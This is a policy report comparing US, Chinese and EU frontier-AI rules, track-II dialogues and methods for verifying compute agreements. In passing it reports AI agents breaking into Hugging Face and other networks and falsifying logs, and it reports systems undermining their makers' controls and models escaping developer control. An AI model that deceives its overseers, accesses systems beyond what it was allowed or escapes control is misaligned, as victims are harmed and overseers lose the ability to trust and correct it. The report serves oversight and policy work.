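| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines for AI behaviour that others can verify | An international body for standards and verification | Hinton; Wei Kai of CAICT, a Chinese state research academy; Zhu Yibo of StepFun |
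| London, April 2026 | Hacking thresholds that trigger tests and delay release | A legal compact; testing capacity in each leading country | The four founders |

The Beijing list is the most specific. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself, or create similarly capable systems, without explicit human approval and help
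- take actions that "unduly" increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines

Most of these lines concern what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. Developers could therefore test for them before release, but a model could also cross one without anyone noticing. OpenAI's agents may have crossed the fourth line when they broke into Hugging Face, depending on what counts as a "serious" loss. The scientists gave no figure for that, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a loss qualifies.

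They went further on enforcement, wanting countries to have access to global markets only if their AI rules passed an international audit. Neither government has come close to accepting this.

In Venice, the scientists discussed how a developer could show that a model stays within the limits. They argued in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) that tests alone give only a rough picture. They wanted developers of the most capable models to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Independent auditors would examine it with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. The scientists also proposed international funds for research on verification, including software records and mechanisms on AI chips, so that states might one day check each other's declarations of large training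 runs.

The Shanghai meeting was about deception by AI systems. The signatories of its statement wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' controls. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, points out that earlier texts had mostly described the danger as a future one.

In London, the scientists focused on terrorists, criminals and lone attackers. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They asked governments to share signs of AI-enabled attacks and to require synthetic DNA companies to screen orders.

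The two governments could agree on this more easily, because neither wants criminals to shut down its hospitals. But the London proposals would still be a burden, much of it on Chinese companies, because the scientists wanted delays set by law and thought them especially important for open-weight models.

Few people from the leading developers have signed. The signatories from the first four meetings include staff of Zhipu, ByteDance, StepFun and Anthropic, but nobody from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek.

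### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings run the other long-standing series. It deals with AI in national security, so its participants are mostly specialists in defence and foreign policy. Brookings reported that by April 2024 they had agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law and remain under appropriate human oversight or control. They had also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

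Much of their work has been on vocabulary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the two teams discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, rather than writing joint ones. This is useful because China defines lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that two delegations could agree to restrict them and mean different things.

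### Did the nuclear idea come from these talks?

Ryan Hass and Kahl published the shared view on human control of nuclear decisions seven months before Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima. Brookings later listed this agreement among the dialogue's contributions in an event announcement. The scholars may have given the presidents the idea, but the sequence alone does not prove it.

However, the American commitment dates from 2022, when Kahl was running the Pentagon's policy office. He joined the unofficial talks after leaving government, so on the American side scholars may have got the idea from officials. The Lima sentence also took more than a year to negotiate, so officials were working on it before Hass and Kahl published anything.

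The talks could more plausibly have influenced Beijing. Chinese scholars had been discussing military AI with Americans since 2019 and could have told their government what Washington was likely to accept. But no negotiator from either country appears to have said publicly that this happened. In the volume by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua credits the presidents with the consensus and calls unofficial dialogue a "supplementary channel", though he would have had good reason to claim more for it.

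The Bletchley summit is a similar case. The scientists met at Ditchley Park from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and published their statement on the eve of the summit. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the statement and the Bletchley Declaration, both of which express concern about losing control of AI. But the governments adopted none of the statement's main proposals, such as compulsory registration and shutdown rules.

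There is better evidence that the scientists had access to officials. After the Beijing meeting, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the organisers' account, and the officials' enthusiasm did not commit them to anything.

The clearest trace of these talks is a framework for managing severe risks that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It includes red lines and early warning indicators for hacking, self-replication and deception. The Venice statement had combined red lines and early warnings ten months before, and two of the laboratory's researchers had signed it. The direction of influence is still uncertain, because the same small group of people was developing these ideas in several places at once. The laboratory's director,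 Zhou Bowen, had proposed his own warning lines and red lines in July 2024, after the Beijing meeting but before the Venice one.

### What rivals can safely discuss

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for the topics on which talks are most likely to succeed. It compares the risks covered and the remedies proposed in more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries. The two sets of documents overlap in their concerns about transparency and reliability, and in their support for involving many kinds of organisations in governance.

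The method shows what both countries are willing to write down, which is a reasonable place to start a conversation but a weaker guide to what they would agree to do. Two governments can both favour "transparency" while one means labels for consumers and the other means inspections of developers. Saad Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, so he has both first-hand experience of such dialogues and a professional interest in them.

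*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers whether joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that, by those criteria, research on verification and on shared safety protocols is suitable for cooperation.

Two institutes can safely compare basic testing methods, but sharing a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon is riskier, because a good test has to describe what a dangerous answer looks like.

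The Singapore Consensus gives rivals a longer list of research problems to choose from. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first edition, which came out of a 2025 conference in Singapore, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, updates it, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and CAICT. The priorities include assessing the risk that people lose control of a system, building secure testing facilities and verifying that a system works as its designers specified.

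A research agenda is easier to sign than the IDAIS statements because it does not call for government restrictions on anyone. That may be why it attracted both a Google laboratory and a Chinese state academy. Its weakness is that signers can agree a problem matters without having to work on it together.

### Objections and replies

R. David Edelman of MIT, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, told Brookings in July 2026 that the dialogue is valuable partly because its members cannot speak for their governments. He said scholars can explore an idea while officials keep "total deniability", and that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study. These are good reasons to value the talks as a source of ideas. But a government that can deny any connection with a proposal can also ignore it without consequence, and both governments have ignored most of the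 IDAIS proposals.

Another objection is that Chinese participants may not speak freely. Many work for state universities or state research bodies, and public disagreement with Beijing could damage their careers. Private meetings help only if participants trust that nobody will report their remarks at home. Still, Chinese scientists and a former vice foreign minister signed a text calling for international audits of national rules, which goes well beyond their government's policy. Either they had some freedom or Beijing was content to let them test the idea. When Chinese scholars stay close to the official line, Americans learn more about what Beijing might accept, though less about the scholars themselves. Concordia AI similarly notes that Chinese experts' published views, though not official policy, help shape the debate in China.

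The security objection is that scientists might reveal what their country's systems can do. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American policy institute IAPS, warns that governments may have good reason to keep offensive capabilities secret. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams reduced this risk in their glossary by using published definitions. For technical work, Dong Ting of Tsinghua argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists can design independent checks that do not expose a model's parameters or trade secrets. Such checks address part of the objection, but they can still reveal what the model can do.

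### Unofficial talks and the five tests

These talks have no authority, but they have been more continuous than any official channel on AI. The Brookings–Tsinghua series has lasted through three American administrations and a pandemic. Hass says progress has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing.

IDAIS deals directly with frontier AI, while the Brookings dialogue covers it mainly where it affects national security. Neither has created any obligations, even for its participants. At the IDAIS meetings at Ditchley and in Beijing, scientists asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but an employee's signature does not bind their company to spend anything. The participants have proposed detailed ways to check compliance, but they have no power to inspect laboratories or data centres.

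## American and Chinese rules compared

China requires companies to put a public chatbot through a government check before launch. The United States has no such requirement, but California makes the largest developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. Both countries call their rules safety rules, but the Chinese check is mostly about the content a model produces, while the state laws are about the damage it could do.

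### Washington's voluntary measures

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that had made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Congress has not passed a replacement.

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) brought back federal testing in a voluntary form in June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified hacking tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence, and its tests cover only hacking, not help with biological weapons.

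The order made the Treasury one of three lead departments for this framework and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. Bessent's department therefore knows the American procedure, which could help if he discusses testing with He Lifeng.

Chinese officials cannot read that procedure. The White House finished the framework by early August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies do not have to say whether they took part, though Sam Altman has said OpenAI submitted Astra. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework.

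Four days after announcing the dialogue with China, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main promises. Each company will monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an outside auditor will check those controls, and a committee of independent directors will receive their reports.

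The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. An auditor could find a serious fault without the government or the other companies learning of it.

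The federal government has some binding powers, such as the export controls it placed on two Anthropic models. The June order also directs prosecutors to prioritize break-ins that use AI. But the main computer crime law mostly covers intentional access, so it fits a deliberate intruder much better than a developer whose agent escaped by accident.

### Three state laws

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law follow the same template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold, but analysts cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* expect about 30 by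 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

California's AI safety law places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and keep it up to date. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* explains that before releasing a model, a developer must also publish a report on its capabilities and intended uses, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, which is important because an agent can escape before its model is released.

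The model does not need any state's approval. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which a company discloses the facts and the public judges them.

Reporting deadlines differ by state. California allows 15 days from discovery and New York 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois also chose 72 hours, and its reports go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California and New York shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

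These duties might not have covered the most serious AI incident of 2026. OpenAI realized on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so California's deadline would have been 4 August. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody appears to have been hurt in the attack. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

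The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and doesn't happen during a test designed to provoke it. The agents' falsified logs might qualify, but OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed both conditions. A duty to report any unauthorized access to someone else's network would have removed this uncertainty.

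Illinois has the strictest audit requirement. From January 2028, developers above the revenue threshold will need an annual independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The attorney general can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue.

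### Congress and the states

Trump has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In February, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill on safety plans and incident reports. The bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

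An order cannot repeal a state law, so the main dispute is now in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers and would bar states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national standard because different state rules are costly for companies. Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia, who wrote the failed bill, replies that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Both spoke at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

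The November elections strengthened Fiefia's side. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, is reworking it so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build new models. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes. As of early December, a federal duty for frontier developers to report incidents was still only a proposal.

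### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has regulated generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. The regulation exempts research and internal use. A company with a public chatbot first assesses the service itself or hires an outside body to assess it. The company then files with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can test the model itself. In practice, the filing works as a licence. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed it.

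A 2024 technical standard, which became a national standard in similar form in 2025, sets out the tests. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. People check at least 1,000 of the answers, and 90% have to be acceptable. Another set contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it has to refuse at least 95% of them.

The first group of risks concerns "core socialist values" and includes subversion and damage to the country's image. The other groups deal with discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights and unreliability in sensitive uses. None specifically addresses a model's ability to hack networks or help build a biological weapon. The pass mark would not suit those dangers either. A bad answer one time in ten may be acceptable for content moderation, but that rate would be dangerous if the bad answers explained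 how to make a pathogen.

Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Some are visible to users, and others are in the file's metadata and identify the service that made it. The labels help against fraud and fake videos, but not against an AI agent operating inside a hospital network, because it leaves no labelled file.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. Its AI article promises state support for research and computing power, and better ethics rules and risk monitoring, but it does not prescribe a test for frontier models. The law also raises the top fine for the worst security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, and lets the police freeze the assets of foreign organizations that seriously harm China's cybersecurity. An American developer might face such a freeze after an accident.

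China has the shortest deadlines for reporting incidents. Since November 2025, ordinary network operators have had four hours to report a serious incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. Serious incidents include leaks of more than a million people's data and direct losses of more than five million yuan. But these rules cover damage to Chinese networks, so they would not require a developer to report a test showing that its model could escape.

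Chinese guidance on frontier risks is voluntary. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025 by a national standards committee and its partners, warns that people could lose control of AI, that models could spread knowledge about weapons, and that open-source release can spread a model's faults. The internet regulator's rules for humanlike chatbots, first drafted in December 2025, cover emotional dependence and the protection of children. It is unclear whether China has any binding rule on autonomous agents that leave their developer's control.

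### Europe's rules for both

The EU's AI Act can bind American and Chinese companies because it covers any general-purpose model that a developer offers in the EU. Its rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission can fine their developers from August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer then has to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold have the same duties.

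A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Developers that sign it are expected to file a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. They are also expected to have outside evaluators test most models of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and no Chinese companies were among the first signatories. Developers that have not signed must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

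The table includes only the main rules that bear on frontier developers.

| Function | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Law: California requires developers to publish results of their own risk assessments; New York and Illinois follow in 2027. Voluntary: federal hacking tests | Law: public services pass an assessment, mostly of content. Voluntary: framework on weapons and loss of control | Law: developers test models that pose systemic risk |
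| Incident reporting | Law: 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois from 2027. Proposed: a federal duty | Law: four hours for serious network incidents, one hour for critical infrastructure | Law: without undue delay. Voluntary: first report in two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | Law: Illinois, from 2028. Voluntary: White House accord. Proposed: FRONTIER Act | No general duty to audit frontier risks; the regulator can inspect services | Law: the Commission can evaluate a model itself. Voluntary: outside evaluators |
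| Penalties | Law: up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in Illinois | Law: orders to suspend a service, and fines of up to 10 million yuan for the worst security failures | Law: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Two models from training to release

Suppose a San Francisco company and a Hangzhou company each release a model in March 2027. The American model is closed and took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and its developer earns $5 billion a year. The Chinese model is open-weight and took a tenth as many operations. Both companies offer their models in Europe.

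Neither company needs a permit to start training. The American company already has a published safety framework and sends the state of California summaries of the risks from using the model internally. The Hangzhou company doesn't have to file anything in China while it keeps its model in the laboratory. But both models exceed the EU threshold, so both companies must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it.

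Before release, the San Francisco company can choose whether to offer its model to the NSA for up to 30 days. It has to publish its risk results under the state laws and carry out the European tests. If the tests show that the model is very good at hacking, no American official can use these laws to forbid its release. The company would have to follow its own framework, and a state could fine it if it didn't.

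The Hangzhou company files its chatbot with the regulator, which tests the chatbot with political questions. The company can pass part of that test with filters that run on its own servers, but those filters aren't included when it uploads the model's weights to an international website. It is unclear whether uploading weights counts as a public service in China, and a user abroad can retrain the model to answer questions it used to refuse.

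American state law would not cover the Hangzhou model either. Crowell & Moring write that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, or "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". The Hangzhou model is accessible there, but at 3 × 10²⁵ operations it is too small to count as a frontier model under those laws.

DeepSeek reported that V3, its main model of December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token (a fragment of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter and token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one thirtieth of the American threshold. Later Chinese models have used more computing, and some may have exceeded the threshold. Still, a threshold based on computing favours companies that can build capable models with less of it, which is how Chinese developers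 have kept up with few chips.

In May, one of the San Francisco company's agents breaks into the computer systems of a hospital in Chengdu. If the damage is serious, the hospital has between one and four hours to tell Chinese authorities. New York's law gives the company 72 hours to report the incident, but only if it meets the law's definition, which is similar to California's. If the agent only copied records, the company may not have to report it to any American authority. Officials in Beijing would then know about the intrusion within hours, and officials in Washington might first hear about it from them.

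A month later, a criminal in a third country uses the Hangzhou model to break into an American hospital. The criminal ran it on their own machines, so the developer has no logs and probably doesn't know about the attack. Of the three sets of rules, only the European one might require the developer to report the attack after learning of it.

Europe could fine the San Francisco company up to $150 million, while California could fine it up to $1 million per violation. The Hangzhou company's maximum fine in Europe would be at least €15 million, but the Commission would struggle to collect if the company has no office or customers there.

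### Whether separate rules are enough

There is a good case for leaving each government to regulate alone. Each has authority over its own developers and can regulate them without trusting the other. Each can also set conditions for foreign products, as China does with its filing system. Fiefia's argument about American states also applies to countries, because governments can try different rules and copy those that work. Nobody yet knows which tests predict real accidents, so a joint rule written now might lock in a poor method. Beijing already has stronger powers over public services than any international agreement is likely to give it.

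This works fairly well for a product sold in a known market, but much less well for a model that causes harm abroad before anyone sells it. OpenAI's agents did their damage during tests. It also fails when an open-weight model falls below one country's threshold and outside another's definition of a service. China could close that gap alone by testing open weights for hacking ability before release, and the American states could lower their threshold. But Chinese officials have little reason to slow their companies down to protect American hospitals unless Washington offers something similar.

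Separate reporting also gives each government only part of the facts. The victim's government knows what happened to the network, and the developer's government can find out why. PYMNTS reports that some organizations never noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into their systems in 2026. A rule that relies on the victim to report produces no report in such cases.

The incident channel could connect the two countries' systems, but, as Abiri points out, only after something has gone wrong. Separate rules leave a larger gap before release, because China's compulsory tests and the American tests cover few of the same dangers.

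### A minimum without new law

The two governments could state a modest common minimum using what they already have:

- before release, leading developers assess in writing whether a model could carry out serious cyberattacks, help make biological or chemical weapons or escape its developer's control
- developers report serious incidents to a named office within 72 hours of discovering them
- the two governments tell each other about incidents that cross the border

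The first point is close to what six American companies promised in the accord and to what China's framework recommends. China's regulator could probably add such questions to its filing process by updating the technical standard. The US government could not require compliance under federal law, though state law already requires the largest companies to publish much the same assessment. American companies outside the accord and below the state thresholds could ignore the point.

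The 72-hour reporting deadline would add little, because large American developers whose models are available in New York will face the same deadline from January 2027, and Chinese network operators already face a shorter one. The limits on what counts as an incident would remain, so the governments would have to ask companies to voluntarily report break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

The federal government also has to receive reports before it can pass them on. California can share them with the federal government, and New York's financial regulator can send them to other government bodies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither has to do so. State and federal officials could agree on a routine for urgent cases without changing the law.

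New York's form would be a good model for the notice. According to IRMI, it includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

This minimum could not include audits or penalties. China has no general audit of frontier risks, and the first mandatory American audits are more than a year away. Neither government can punish a company for breaking a promise made in a joint statement.

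### Political content and free speech

Any joint text would have to use the word "safety" carefully. China's internet regulator considers a model unsafe if it criticizes the Communist Party, and requires the company to fix it before launch. The First Amendment would prevent the US government from enforcing such a rule, and no administration could agree to a safety test that included it.

The US government tries to influence the political content of AI models mainly through what it buys. Under a July 2025 order, federal agencies may buy only language models that put accuracy and "ideological neutrality" first, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Companies that don't sell to the government can ignore the order, whereas Chinese companies must meet China's content rules to run a public chatbot.

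Companies could also challenge the state laws on free-speech grounds, by claiming that a requirement to publish a safety framework forces them to speak. States could respond with Akerman's comparison to securities law, since American courts have long accepted compulsory disclosure to investors. Requiring private reports to a government office would probably be even easier to defend. A joint rule would therefore face fewer legal objections in the United States if it covered hacking tests and incident notices and left the content of AI models' ordinary answers to each country.

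The fight over federal pre-emption of state AI laws creates a different problem for Chinese negotiators. States impose the strongest American duties on frontier developers, but Beijing cannot negotiate with states. It can negotiate with the president, who has spent a year trying to weaken those duties. Congress may replace them, add to them or do nothing in 2027. A joint text that specified only the required result, such as a report within 72 hours, would survive any of these outcomes better than one tied to a particular American law.

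## How compliance with an agreement could be checked

The United States and China could agree on the same tests or limits, but each would still have to rely on the other's account of what happens in its data centres. Arms control treaties deal with this problem through verification, meaning ways for one state to check that another keeps an agreement. Some methods that could work for AI already exist for other purposes, such as catching chip smugglers, but those that could show what a chip has been computing are mostly prototypes.

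### What there would be to check

An agreement could limit large training runs, require tests before release or forbid certain uses. The best-known draft on training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk. In its draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of 10²⁴ operations or more. That threshold is about a third of the computation DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that two other proposals set the threshold a thousand times higher.

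If an agreement required tests before release, the other side would want to know that the developer ran them on the model it later released. Both countries can already do some of this checking domestically. In the US, CAISI says it has completed about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service. But neither country's rules give an outside evaluator continuing access to a laboratory during training, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

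Limits on use are the hardest to check, because running a finished model can take very few chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) covers unauthorized development and leaves prohibited uses to future work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) predicts that rules for computation in data centres could become verifiable after five years of serious effort, but that rules for AI weapons would remain only partly verifiable.

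For rules on large-scale training and deployment, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four claims that a verifier would have to confirm:

- the developer really did the work it declared
- that work complied with the rules
- the chips at known sites did no other large job
- nobody has a hidden site with enough chips to matter

A cheat would choose whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the whole system is only about as strong as its weakest check.

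### The size of a training run

Suppose an agreement forbids a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold in the American state laws. To finish the run in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, a developer would need 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run would take about 160,000 chips. At 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, the run would draw about 225 MW, roughly as much as 190,000 American homes.

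These assumptions fit Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. It can do almost 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usually used in training, and large runs achieve about 40% of that. Koopmanschap and Barten use a lower figure of about 1 kW per chip, which would give 160 MW. The newer B200 does more than twice as much work and draws perhaps 2 kW.

The amount of computing monitors would have to look for also shrinks over time, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, the same capability would need about an eighth of the computing after two years.

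| Assumptions | Today | Same capability in two years |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 160,000 chips, 225 MW | 18,000 chips, 25 MW |
| B200, 90 days | 71,000 chips, 143 MW | 8,000 chips, 16 MW |
| B200 with 8-bit arithmetic, 90 days | 36,000 chips, 71 MW | 4,000 chips, 8 MW |
| H100, run spread over a year | 40,000 chips, 55 MW | 4,400 chips, 6 MW |

Every run in the middle column is a large industrial project. Those in the right-hand column could fit into an ordinary commercial data centre, and a government could also split them across several sites. Twenty linked sites could share the 18,000 chips, with 900 chips and 1.25 MW each, though training across distant sites is less efficient. The strictest proposal would cover even smaller runs, starting at 10²⁴ operations. A 90-day run of that size needs only about 320 H100s and half a megawatt.

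Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. It could still let governments watch the newest systems and prepare defences before others can build similar systems.

### What each method offers

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival learns | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and inspections | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | Locations, chip numbers, building layouts | Exist for exported chips |
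| Chip registry | Chips that leave their recorded owner or site | Total computing power and who owns it | Proposed; could start within a year |
| Location checks by signal delay | Chips far from their declared location | Approximate location | Proposed; uses existing technology |
| Satellite images and power data | Sites above about 10 MW | Mostly what is visible from outside; power records add more | Exist |
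| Security features in chips | Programs that do not match the declaration | Only a test result, if the security holds | Exist, but probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps and sensors | Work that does not match the declaration | Only a test result, if the security holds | Prototypes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Potentially anything staff know | Exist in other fields |

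### Inspections and chip registries

Inspectors would start from a list of data centres and compare the serial numbers of the chips on site with those on the list. They could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an operator had swapped 5% of the chips for dummies, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one dummy. If only 1% were dummies, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

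Fake servers can deceive inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an alleged scheme in which non-working replicas with serial-number stickers stood in for servers already sent to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The paper recommends that a company name its representatives before a visit, and that inspectors check those people's credentials on arrival and confirm that the machines run.

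Avellar and Grunewald rate in-person visits as highly effective but costly and invasive. Video tours are cheaper, but an operator could stage them or use AI to fake the footage. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking an owner, at short notice, to send back a randomly chosen chip, which the owner cannot do if they have sold it.

With a registry, inspectors would know which chips to expect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so new chips are fairly easy to track from the factory. China would have to let monitors into the plants that make its own chips.

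Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, but about a million chips would still be unaccounted for, enough for six runs of 160,000 chips each. Some of the chips in China are also there in violation of American law, and Beijing would be unlikely to declare them unless Washington promised not to use the declaration against their owners.

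Chips could also help verify their own location. A server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km away. Avellar and Grunewald think this could work within about a year, while Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years. The estimates differ partly because the shorter one is for export enforcement, while the longer one assumes a state that might extract a chip's secret signing key and fake its replies.

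This method suits export controls better than a US–China agreement, because the US government already knows that most of China's declared chips are in China. To check compliance with an agreement, it would want to know which building they are in and what they are being used for.

### Satellites and electricity

Satellites are useful because they can observe data centres without permission. Large data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and has cooling towers that are unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling units found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

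The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin, coming from a single open-source study. An automated classifier in that study found every data centre above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not test deliberately hidden sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret site with as many as 100,000 chips.

Electricity records could narrow the search for data centres used for training, since training chips draw power steadily day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and a foreign government cannot compel utilities to share their records. Neither electricity records nor satellite images show what a data centre is computing, and from above, one that is training a forbidden model looks much the same as one that is answering customers' questions.

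### Watching the chips at work

A verifier could check what chips are doing without seeing a company's secrets. The data centre records a short digital fingerprint of the code and data it uses. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if someone changed the data later. The verifier picks some of the declared work at random, and the company sends the original data to a secure data centre that both governments have inspected. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, repeat the work, compare the results and release only the verdict.

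The verifier then has to show that the chips had no time for anything else. At a site with 160,000 chips, an 18,000-chip run would use only 11% of the capacity, so it could go undetected if monitoring left 15% of the chips' time unexplained.

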